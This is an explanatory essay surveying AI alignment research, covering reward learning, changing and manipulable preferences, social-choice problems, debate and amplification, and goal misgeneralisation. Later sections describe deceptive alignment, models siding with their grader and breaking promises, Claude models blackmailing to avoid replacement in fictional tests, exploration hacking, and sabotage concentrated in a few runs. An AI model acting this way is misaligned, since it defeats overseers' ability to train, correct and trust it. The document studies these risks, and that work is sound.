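Experiments can't settle questions of value, such as whether a town should build a bridge or a library. For these questions, IRL and CIRL assume that a reward function describes what someone wants and stays the same while the machine learns it. But people's choices may not express their values, their preferences may change, they may disagree with each other, and they may not yet have a view on some questions.

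### Choices, preferences and values

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes several things a machine could be aligned with, including people's instructions, their intentions, the preferences their choices reveal, the preferences they would have under ideal conditions, their interests and their values. These often differ. For example, someone who reads the news on their phone at two in the morning reveals a preference to keep reading. On reflection they would prefer to sleep, and they may value being patient with their children the next day.

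A machine could treat the late-night reading as a mistake if its model of humans allows for such mistakes. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that even a correct list of preferences leaves out too much. It shows which options a person prefers, but not why. Someone who never orders steak may care about animals, the climate or the price, and each reason implies a different choice when a restaurant adds lab-grown steak to its menu.

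A standard reward function also scores each situation separately, so it can't express the wish to keep a promise unless the description of the situation includes the promise. And there is no obvious way to weigh some values against each other. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of choosing between a democracy where one risks severe poverty and a country with material security but no political freedom. Someone who can't rank the two has incomplete preferences, which a single number for each option can't represent.

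Russell replies that he never meant values in the moral sense. His 2019 book *Human Compatible*, in a passage Gardels quotes in *Human-Compatible AI*, proposes that machines learn to predict, for each person, "which life that person would prefer" and treat their predictions as highly uncertain. Such preferences cover far more than what people click on. A machine can also learn from what people ask for, allow and forbid, and it doesn't have to resolve moral dilemmas to avoid a catastrophe.

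Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that reward functions work for limited tasks, such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people usually know how to trade quality against cost. The objection therefore limits reward learning to such tasks rather than ruling it out. For a general assistant, they propose aiming instead for a standard of how a good assistant behaves. Such an assistant would help someone understand the choice between the two countries without trying to make it for them. They point out that RLHF already works partly in this way, since raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless, not whether they would want it for themselves.

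### Preferences that a machine can change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study what happens when a person's preferences change while a machine is helping them. In one of their examples, a woman with health problems tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. The assistant can't satisfy both her earlier and her later preferences.

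The problem is worse if the machine can cause the change. In another example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a viewer who doesn't want to see them. He rates the first showing at −100, but it turns him into a believer, and he rates each later showing at +100. The total is zero after two showings and +100 after three, so a system that maximises his satisfaction at each moment will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

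Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding which of a person's preferences should count. Four of them give these results:

| Whose preferences count | What the system does |
|---|---|
| The viewer's at each moment | Converts him, given three steps or more |
| The viewer's at the end | Converts him, even with only one step |
| The viewer's at the start | Leaves a sceptic alone, but keeps a believer a believer |
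| All those he could come to have | Does nothing |

The second rule resembles ordinary RLHF, in which people rate an answer after it has had its effect on them. The third would prevent a believer from ever changing his mind, although it looks the safest. It can also change people in ways they come to regret. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, but who would hate the life once he had it. A system that follows his original ambition makes him a poet and keeps him one. Under the fourth rule, the system may act only if the person would rate the result at least as highly as inaction under every set of preferences they could come to have. In the viewer's case, only inaction meets that condition.

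Planning less far ahead removes some of these incentives, because the system has less time to benefit from changing someone. But a system that considers only the next click has an incentive to show clickbait, which gets the click but later loses the user's trust. Carroll and colleagues also proved that, in a simple class of problems where the change is permanent, a system that plans far enough ahead will always change the person if the changed preferences are easier to satisfy on average. Over a long enough period, the gains outweigh any initial loss.

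One reply is that people whose preferences seem to change are often discovering what they already liked, as with the film viewer who settles on thrillers. A machine could then aim at what people would want if they were better informed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider this a partial solution. It doesn't help when someone takes up a new way of life, or when their wants have shrunk to fit what is available to them, because neither the old nor the new preferences are better informed. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) lists changing preferences among the open problems for assistance games. He asks whether a machine should act on a person's preferences in 2022, their preferences in 2035 or some average of the two, and warns that the machine might gradually mould people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy.

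Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people help friends and children whose preferences are changing, even without a theory of how to do it. That is a good reason to expect acceptable assistants. But the assumption of a fixed reward function still fails for any system that works with someone for years and can influence them. The assumption is usually harmless for a task that takes an afternoon.

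### A majority that runs in a circle

Suppose three residents have to decide what a machine should build on an empty plot.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | Playground | Library | Clinic |
| Emil | Library | Clinic | Playground |
| Farah | Clinic | Playground | Library |

Dana and Farah prefer the playground to the library. Dana and Emil prefer the library to the clinic. Emil and Farah prefer the clinic to the playground. Each resident has a consistent ranking, but the two-to-one majorities form a cycle, known as a Condorcet cycle.

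An assistance game needs one reward function that the players share. To follow the majority, that function would have to score the playground above the library, the library above the clinic, and the clinic above the playground, but no three numbers can satisfy all three conditions. Voting in rounds doesn't help, because the order of the votes decides the result. The clinic wins if the residents first choose between the playground and the library, but the playground wins if they start with the library and the clinic.

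RLHF produces a reward function even when people disagree. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys work that applies the mathematics of voting to alignment. With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible reward model, RLHF ranks answers as a Borda count does, by how often people prefer each one to a randomly chosen alternative. This favours answers that most people find acceptable over those that some love and others hate.

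In the residents' case, each building gets 50 percent of the votes on average, so all three tie. If someone adds a second library plan that differs only in the colour of the roof, and the residents are evenly split between the two library plans, the duplicate makes the playground win. The playground beats both libraries and loses only to the clinic, so its average rises to 56 percent, while each library stays at 50 and the clinic drops to 44. Language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer, so this is a realistic problem for RLHF. Researchers can correct for it by giving less weight to answers that have many near-duplicates, but then someone has to define how similar two answers must be to count as the same.

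Another rule chooses by lottery, which in the residents' case gives each building a one-third chance. No other choice would beat this lottery in a majority vote on average. If raters reliably pick the answer they like better, the lottery also limits the worst-case loss of total satisfaction about as well as any rule based on anonymous comparisons can. It suits a chatbot that answers the same question thousands of times, because different views get a share of the answers, but a town that will build only once would be leaving its decision to chance.

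### Adding up what people want

Russell would handle disagreement by having a machine learn a separate model of each person's preferences and maximise the sum. He told Gardels that an action affecting only one group would then reflect that group's preferences. When groups conflict, whoever decides has to make a trade-off, whether that is an AI system, the United Nations or a company.

A 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi supports this approach. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain that if everyone, including the machine, maximises expected utility and holds the same beliefs, and the machine respects every unanimous preference, then its utility function must be a weighted sum of the people's utility functions. The theorem doesn't determine the weights. When people hold different beliefs about the future, the weights shift towards those whose predictions come true, according to Russell's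 slides, published by the Future of Life Institute (2019). A resident who wrongly predicted that nobody would use the clinic would then have less influence over later decisions.

Adding also requires a common scale. Suppose the machine has scored the residents' preferences as follows:

| | Playground | Library | Clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Emil | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| Farah | 5 | 0 | 10 |
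| Total | 15 | 19 | 12 |
| Total if Farah's scores count double | 20 | 19 | 22 |

The library wins, unless Farah cares twice as much as the scores indicate, in which case the clinic wins. Her behaviour can't show which is true because it doesn't determine the scale of her rewards. This ambiguity is harmless when there is only one person, but with three people, the choice of what to build depends on how their rewards are scaled.

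People may also have a reason to mislead the machine. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) shows that an assistance game with several people is no longer fully cooperative, because the machine serves the group while each person wants their own way. Suppose a heating system learns its target temperature by averaging two flatmates' settings. One wants 18 degrees and the other wants 22. If both are honest, the system chooses 20. But if the second flatmate sets the dial to 26, the average is 22, which is what she wants. Allan Gibbard proved that the only rules that never reward such misreporting are those that restrict the outcome to two options, those that let one person choose, and random mixtures of such rules.

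Fickinger and colleagues found a partial solution. If the flatmate has to live at 26 degrees while the system is learning, exaggerating makes her uncomfortable, and if the discomfort is great enough, honesty is her best strategy. In a vote among three people on three options, giving each person's own choice a direct consequence for them cut the share of preferences that made dishonesty worthwhile from a third to a ninth. But the remedy gets weaker as the machine gets more powerful. In the paperclip game, the machine made 90 items to the person's two, so a person would lose little by making the wrong two.

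Because people disagree about values, observation alone cannot produce one reward function for humanity. Combining their values requires a rule, and choosing that rule is itself a value judgement. As Russell points out, human institutions face the same choice. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that society should have many AI systems, each following standards that the people it affects have agreed on, instead of one system that optimises for everyone. Learning one person's preferences remains useful for tasks that affect nobody else.

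### Values people have yet to form

People sometimes have to answer questions that are new to them. Someone deciding whether their elderly mother should move in with them may never have made a similar choice, so nothing in their past behaviour shows the answer. They work it out by thinking, talking to relatives and imagining the result.

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people often form preferences when asked about them. In experiments by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people liked a medical treatment better when told how many patients survive than when told how many die, although the probabilities were identical. People also tend to value an option more after choosing it, especially if they were unsure beforehand. A machine that asks people what they want may therefore help create the preferences it is trying to learn.

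A defender of IRL can reply that the machine should predict what the person would conclude after careful thought. This works if the person would reach the same conclusion whatever order the considerations came in. Otherwise, the person could reach several conclusions, and the machine has no fact to learn until they settle on one. A better reply is that the machine can wait. Russell notes that a machine with no information about someone's preferences will still generally take actions that give the person more options. It could look into home care and reserve a place in a nursing home without choosing between them.

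The objection therefore rules out learning such values from past conduct, but not helping people form them. Discussion can also break a majority cycle. If it persuaded Farah to prefer the library to the playground, the library would beat both alternatives by two votes to one. But whoever chose the arguments she heard could have steered the result, and a machine leading the discussion has the same opportunity to influence people as the system that showed conspiracy theories.

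### Whose judgement do amplification and debate extend?

IDA and debate rely on a person's judgement, but somebody still has to choose that person and tell them what counts as a good answer. In the public transit example, two people who give different weight to construction costs and disruption could produce different models, even if both split the question perfectly.

In debate, the most useful answer depends on what the judge wants. If Dana judges a debate about the empty plot, the playground should win, and if Emil judges it, the library should. If all three vote, the debate has no stable winner, even when neither debater lies and no judge makes a mistake. If Alice proposes the playground, Bob can propose the clinic and win two to one, and he can also beat any other building she names. If they must choose at the same time, the best strategy is to pick each building at random with a one-third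 chance, which is the lottery again.

Gabriel observed that methods for learning values from people don't avoid the question of which values to use. The question "simply returns in different guises". He was writing about IRL and related methods, but the same is true of the methods discussed here. Written principles don't avoid the question either. Halpern and colleagues point out that a constitution is itself made by combining people's principles, and that someone must still decide what to do when those principles conflict.

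This restricts the use of IDA and debate much less than the use of IRL. The residents could accept the same judge on how many patients the clinic would treat or whether the library's budget adds up, and the answers might change their rankings. IDA and debate can extend human judgement on such questions without settling what the town should value.

### Keeping the judge up to date

A judge's values can also go out of date. Mai, Kaczér and colleagues (2025), in *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values*, are concerned about methods such as recursive reward modelling, in which people help to align the first model and AI systems then do all the later supervision. If people's values change afterwards, the later models won't reflect the change.

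Their proposal uses two models. A human-level model stands in for people, and developers regularly retrain it on new human feedback. A more capable model, the planner, splits a hard task into parts that the human-level model can solve and judge. The planner then combines the solutions, and a program checks whether the result is correct. The planner's reward depends on both this check and the judgements of the parts. Unlike in IDA, no person has to work out how to split the task. When people's values change, retraining updates the human-level model's judgements, which then influence how the planner learns.

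The proposal depends on the assumption that if the parts reflect people's values, the planner will learn to combine them in a way that does too. Mai and colleagues call this part-to-complete generalisation. In their example, an AI agent booking a restaurant for a group has to ask each guest which restaurants they like, find one that suits everyone and reserve a table. Each part is harmless. But if the agent reserves a table at every restaurant anyone mentions before it looks for one they all like, six guests who name three restaurants each could leave it with 18 reservations.

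Mai and colleagues suggest allowing only simple ways of combining the parts, keeping each part hard enough that little of the reasoning is left for the combination, and having the human-level model judge a summary of the whole plan. They haven't tested any of this. The method also needs a program that can check the final answer. Such programs exist for some coding tasks, but not for deciding what a town should build.

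Regular retraining would keep the system up to date when people change their preferences for their own reasons, but it can't distinguish those changes from ones the system caused. Carroll and colleagues warn that someone whose preferences a system has locked in may express the same preferences again when developers next ask. The converted viewer would say he wants more conspiracy theories, and the updated model would learn to provide them.

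## Would a correct training signal be enough to make a system trustworthy?

An AI system could learn the wrong aim even if everyone agreed on what it should do and the judge who scored its work never made a mistake. This is called goal misgeneralisation, and it can happen because very different aims can lead to the same actions throughout training.

### Different aims, equal scores

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) recounts the case of an agent rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. Both behaviours earned full reward in training, so the reward could not favour the one the researchers wanted. Developers who try to infer a system's aim from its behaviour therefore face the same ambiguity as the machine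 in inverse reinforcement learning.

Evan Hubinger and four co-authors described the general problem in the 2019 paper *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They used the term "inner alignment" for getting a system to adopt its training objective as its own. Their most worrying case was deceptive alignment, in which a system has a different long-term goal, understands that training could change that goal, and so has a reason to behave well until training ends.

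Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, restates the argument in four steps:

1. Companies have an economic reason to train AI systems on long tasks in the real world, such as running a business. Gathering resources and influence helps with most of these tasks.
2. Enough training of this kind produces a system that consistently pursues long-term goals.
3. Whatever its goal, such a system usually does best to act as its developers want during training, so that the goal survives.
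4. Once it does so, its scores no longer depend on the goal, and training puts no pressure on the goal to change.

The second step is open to doubt, because AI systems have become very capable without ruthlessly pursuing a single goal in every situation. Hubinger replies that developers had done little long-horizon training by November 2025, so the absence of the problem was weak evidence against the second step.

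This argument applies to all four proposals. The proofs about assistance games describe a machine defined as maximising the person's reward, but a neural network that plays such games well in training may have learned a different goal. In the 2018 exchange on amplification, Yudkowsky raised a similar doubt about models that only approximately imitate a good person. A debater could learn either to tell the truth or to win, and with a perfect judge both goals would produce the same speeches.

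### Models that side with their grader

A system could learn the wrong aim even without long-term plans, by learning to do whatever it expects to earn a high score, which Højmark and colleagues call reward-seeking. The usual remedy is to add training cases where the wrong aim and the right one lead to different behaviour. Moving the coin would have worked in the video game. But a reward-seeking model that correctly predicts its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs, will get full marks in the new cases too.

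The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed what a model had learned about the grader. They had a language model write thousands of documents, such as memos and news articles, in which OpenAI's grader prefers one coding style and users prefer another. They trained one copy of the model being tested on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If each copy then writes code in the style it was taught the grader prefers, the model is following the grader. The documents never described AI models acting on these preferences, so the copies had no examples of this behaviour to imitate.

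The researchers had to set the two parties against each other because a model that learned only the grader's preference might assume that users shared it, and follow it for the users' sake. They also avoided stating the preferences in the prompt, since a capable model may recognise this as a test. To check the method, they trained three models: one to please a grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right party in most comparisons, but the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks.

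They then studied four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3, which used reinforcement learning to improve its capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the model increasingly sided with the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law as training went on. The results changed much less when the conflict was between two of those three.

Another test, on honesty, required the model to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to complete its task. One copy had learned that the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

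| Share of promises broken | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

For coding style, the researchers measure such differences in log-odds, because percentages near 0 or 100 have little room to move. The difference is 4.2 late in training (ln(0.87/0.13) − ln(0.09/0.91)), compared with 0.75 early in training.

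The 9 percent is as troubling as the 87 percent. After learning that honesty earns reward, the late model kept its promises more often than the early one, so an evaluation under those conditions would have rated it safer.

These versions of o3 are not the ones people use. The increase was smaller and less certain on two of the four main coding tests, and some unnoticed feature of the documents may have favoured the grader. But the method also gave the expected result for models that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. For one coding style, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5.

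If a debate replaced a weak grader, a reward-seeking model would probably behave better while the debate continued. Developers could not infer from this how the model would behave when nobody was judging it or when it could influence the judge.

### Training that carries over to new situations

Other experiments are more encouraging, because some training changes behaviour in situations very unlike those it covers. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) starts with fictional tests in which Claude models, working as agents, sometimes did something seriously unethical, such as blackmail, to reach a goal or avoid replacement. The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI turning down very similar temptations. Every example showed the right behaviour, but the rate of misconduct fell only from 22 to 15 percent. When the AI in the examples also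 reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3 percent.

The best results came from training on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI only gives advice. With 3 million tokens of these conversations, the rate fell to about 1 percent, while examples resembling the test took about 85 million tokens to reach that level. Training on the advice conversations also improved the model's results in a broader automated audit, which training on the test-like examples did not. Training directly on cases like the test therefore lowered the rate on the test but made the remaining problem harder to detect.

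What a model reads before this training also affects its behavior. In one experiment, documents about Claude's constitution, combined with stories about AIs behaving well, reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent. In tests on a smaller model, the benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave models documents about a specification of how they should behave, then put them through alignment training. Two models that received identical alignment training could adopt different values if they had read about different specifications. The same training signal therefore fits more than one set of values, but developers have some influence over which set a model learns.

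These results weaken the claim that training can teach only the behaviour it scores. They can't show why a model behaves well, since a principled model and a reward-seeking one could both do well in an audit. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit faulty rewards, and they acknowledge that their audits can't rule out situations in which Claude would take catastrophic action.

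### A safety case that doesn't depend on the system's aims

Developers might not need to know what a system is aiming at if they keep judging it. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, which Buhl, Pfau and others at the UK AI Security Institute published in May 2025, follows this idea. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. This one concerns a slightly superhuman AI that does research inside an AI company. One copy advises the staff and cannot run code. Another works for perhaps 12 hours in a datacentre with no outside connection, then sends back a research paper, and the developers reset the datacentre. The questions put to the AI exclude value judgements.

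The argument has four main claims.

| Claim | What it needs | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| The system has learned to play the debate game well | Training that has tried all the strategies likely to score well | Any known way to guarantee this |
| A system that plays well is nearly always correct | A sound debate protocol, stable arguments and reliable human verdicts | Evidence of stability and of sufficiently reliable verdicts |
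| Its error rate stays low in use | Debate and training that continue throughout its use | Proof that the continued training works as designed |
| A low error rate is safe enough | A setting in which serious harm takes many bad actions | Detailed arguments for threats other than sabotaged research |

The first claim could fail through exploration hacking, in which a debater avoids a strong argument so that training never reinforces it. Its scores would level off as if it had reached its best play, even though it hadn't tried better strategies. One proposed check is to freeze one debater and keep training its opponent. If the frozen debater's reward hardly falls, it was probably not holding back. Buhl and colleagues offer several such ideas but expect developers will also need new techniques for examining a model's internal workings.

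They had prover-estimator debate in mind for the second claim. Its proof has since appeared, but it still requires stable arguments and doesn't make the human verdicts reliable. Irving, a co-author of the safety case, has pointed out that systematic human bias could lead to unsafe answers even if people judged every branch of a debate. Better training would then only make the system reproduce the wrong answers more accurately.

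The third and fourth claims limit the damage from the errors that remain. If one bad decision can do at most ρ damage, and the developers retrain after every k decisions, the system can do at most ρk damage between retrainings. Developers can tolerate this when ρ is small, but if a single decision could be catastrophic, retraining afterwards would be too late.

A low average error rate also doesn't rule out sabotage, because a system could concentrate its bad actions in a few runs. Suppose that each run produces one paper and has 1,000 actions, that one action in 1,000 is bad on average, and that sabotaging a paper takes ten bad actions. If bad actions occur at random, only about one run in nine million will contain ten or more. But a system that could choose when to act badly might take ten bad actions in every tenth run and none in the others. It could then sabotage a tenth of the papers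 with the same average error rate.

The safety case therefore requires that separate runs can't coordinate, and it adds a check on each finished paper. The developers have a version of the model, trained for checking, debate the paper several times, and they use the paper only if it passes every time. Buhl and colleagues admit that a system might interfere with the reset, or that separate runs might coordinate without communicating, since they all use the same underlying model. A series of papers could also mislead people without containing a false statement.

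Buhl and colleagues conclude that their argument "is not strong with current techniques", and that its low-stakes assumption probably won't hold for the most dangerous superhuman systems. The argument does replace a vague question about hidden goals with the more definite question of whether training has missed a strategy that would score better. They hope that early systems, under sufficiently careful conditions, could do the research needed to make later ones safe.

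### What leading researchers expected in 2026

Hubinger calls most current language models "pretty well aligned". As of late 2025, people could still review what models did and find the faults, so he worries about the future instead. In early 2024, he estimated the chance of catastrophe from three sources. He gave 5 to 10 percent for the initial training on text, and has since lowered that estimate to between 1 and 5 percent. He gave 10 to 15 percent for reinforcement learning that brings out a misaligned character, and 20 to 25 percent for training on long tasks in the real world, which he still considers the most concerning.

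He also expected models to become better at hiding misalignment. The misaligned models found so far had mostly shown it in their written reasoning. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of awareness of a grader in around 5 percent of sampled training episodes, even though neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned grading. Awareness of a grader isn't misconduct, but it can influence what a model does, and developers who read only the written reasoning would miss it.

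Irving, now chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, told 80,000 Hours that the large laboratories are combining character training, scalable oversight and close monitoring. He thinks this "could work" but knows of no strong argument that it will. He is unsure whether these methods will generalise, because all the evidence comes from systems that are not yet superintelligent. He gave the example of Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot that had learned to avoid racism when answering factual questions. When his team also trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems.

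The best reply is that Sparrow was a weak model and that more capable models generalise better. Irving accepts that this may be true but thinks laboratories rely on it too heavily. He also rejects the argument that models trained on tasks lasting a week or a month won't learn to carry out plans lasting years. He argues that a long plan can consist of steps that each take less than a week.

Yudkowsky is much more pessimistic. *The Problem*, which he wrote with Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), argues that a superintelligence is very likely to pursue the wrong goals, and that building one with anything like current methods would probably lead to human extinction. He and Irving debated scalable oversight at a conference in August 2026, and gustaf (2026) published the exchange in *Transcript* on 14 November. Yudkowsky began by saying that aligning a superintelligence is "kind of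 beyond the reach of current human institutions". Irving raised a hand to indicate high disagreement, a signal the two had agreed on.

Irving's disagreement doesn't mean he thinks a solution is at hand. Resolution, an organisation that he and others announced in June 2026 under the name Sequent, describes its plan as a set of theoretical and experimental bets that could all fail. One aim is to prove that, given enough training and data, a method such as debate would make unsafe behaviour acceptably rare. Resolution doesn't expect to prove this for neural networks, so it would prove it for idealised training and then try to bring real training as close to the ideal as possible. Coefficient Giving has granted it $160 million, of which $52 million depends on its hiring and need for computing power.

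According to Patel's summary of their November 2026 interview in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano thinks that better graders will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence.

Several weak approaches together may offer better odds than any one alone. If five approaches each had a 30 percent chance of success and failed independently, the chance that at least one would work is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 percent. But an unexpected change in how models generalise beyond human level could make several approaches fail at once. Developers would also have to recognise which approach had worked before relying on it.

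### Could AI systems solve the rest?

According to Patel's summary, Christiano hopes that AI systems will work out the solution themselves as they rapidly become more capable. In the strongest case for this, each generation of systems would only have to be trustworthy enough for the next piece of work, not perfectly aligned. A system that people can still oversee might do years of research in months, and people could use the results to train its successor.

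Early results give this some support. Anthropic set AI agents to work on ten alignment failures and described the results as "early positive signals" that such work could soon become practical. But its evaluations are only proxies for real-world misalignment, and it did not test whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

Checking the research is harder than producing it quickly. An AI rewarded for research that people find convincing may learn to write convincing papers about methods that don't work. Irving has warned that "people love to be optimistic that new safety schemes might work", a bias that debate could pass on to the trained system. Even an honest system could choose the wrong definition or run an uninformative experiment, and human experts might not notice.

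Some results are easier to check. A computer can verify a formal proof, although people still have to decide whether its assumptions fit real systems. Researchers can also test a method on models in which they have planted a flaw, as Højmark and colleagues did with the models trained to please a particular party. This shows whether the method finds flaws that people know how to plant, but a flaw that develops by itself in a more capable model may be harder to find.

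Hubinger supports handing as much alignment research as possible to AI but gives several reasons for people to keep doing it themselves. An AI that does this research must itself be aligned, which may require solving some of the hard problems first. People who have not worked on those problems can't tell it what to do or judge its progress. The AI might also need more time than a race between companies allows.

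Resolution is investing heavily in automated research, but it isn't confident that this will work in time, even if the AI systems involved aren't scheming. Christiano puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development doesn't slow down. He argues that laboratories should pause algorithmic progress until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Irving told 80,000 Hours that the right time to slow down is now.
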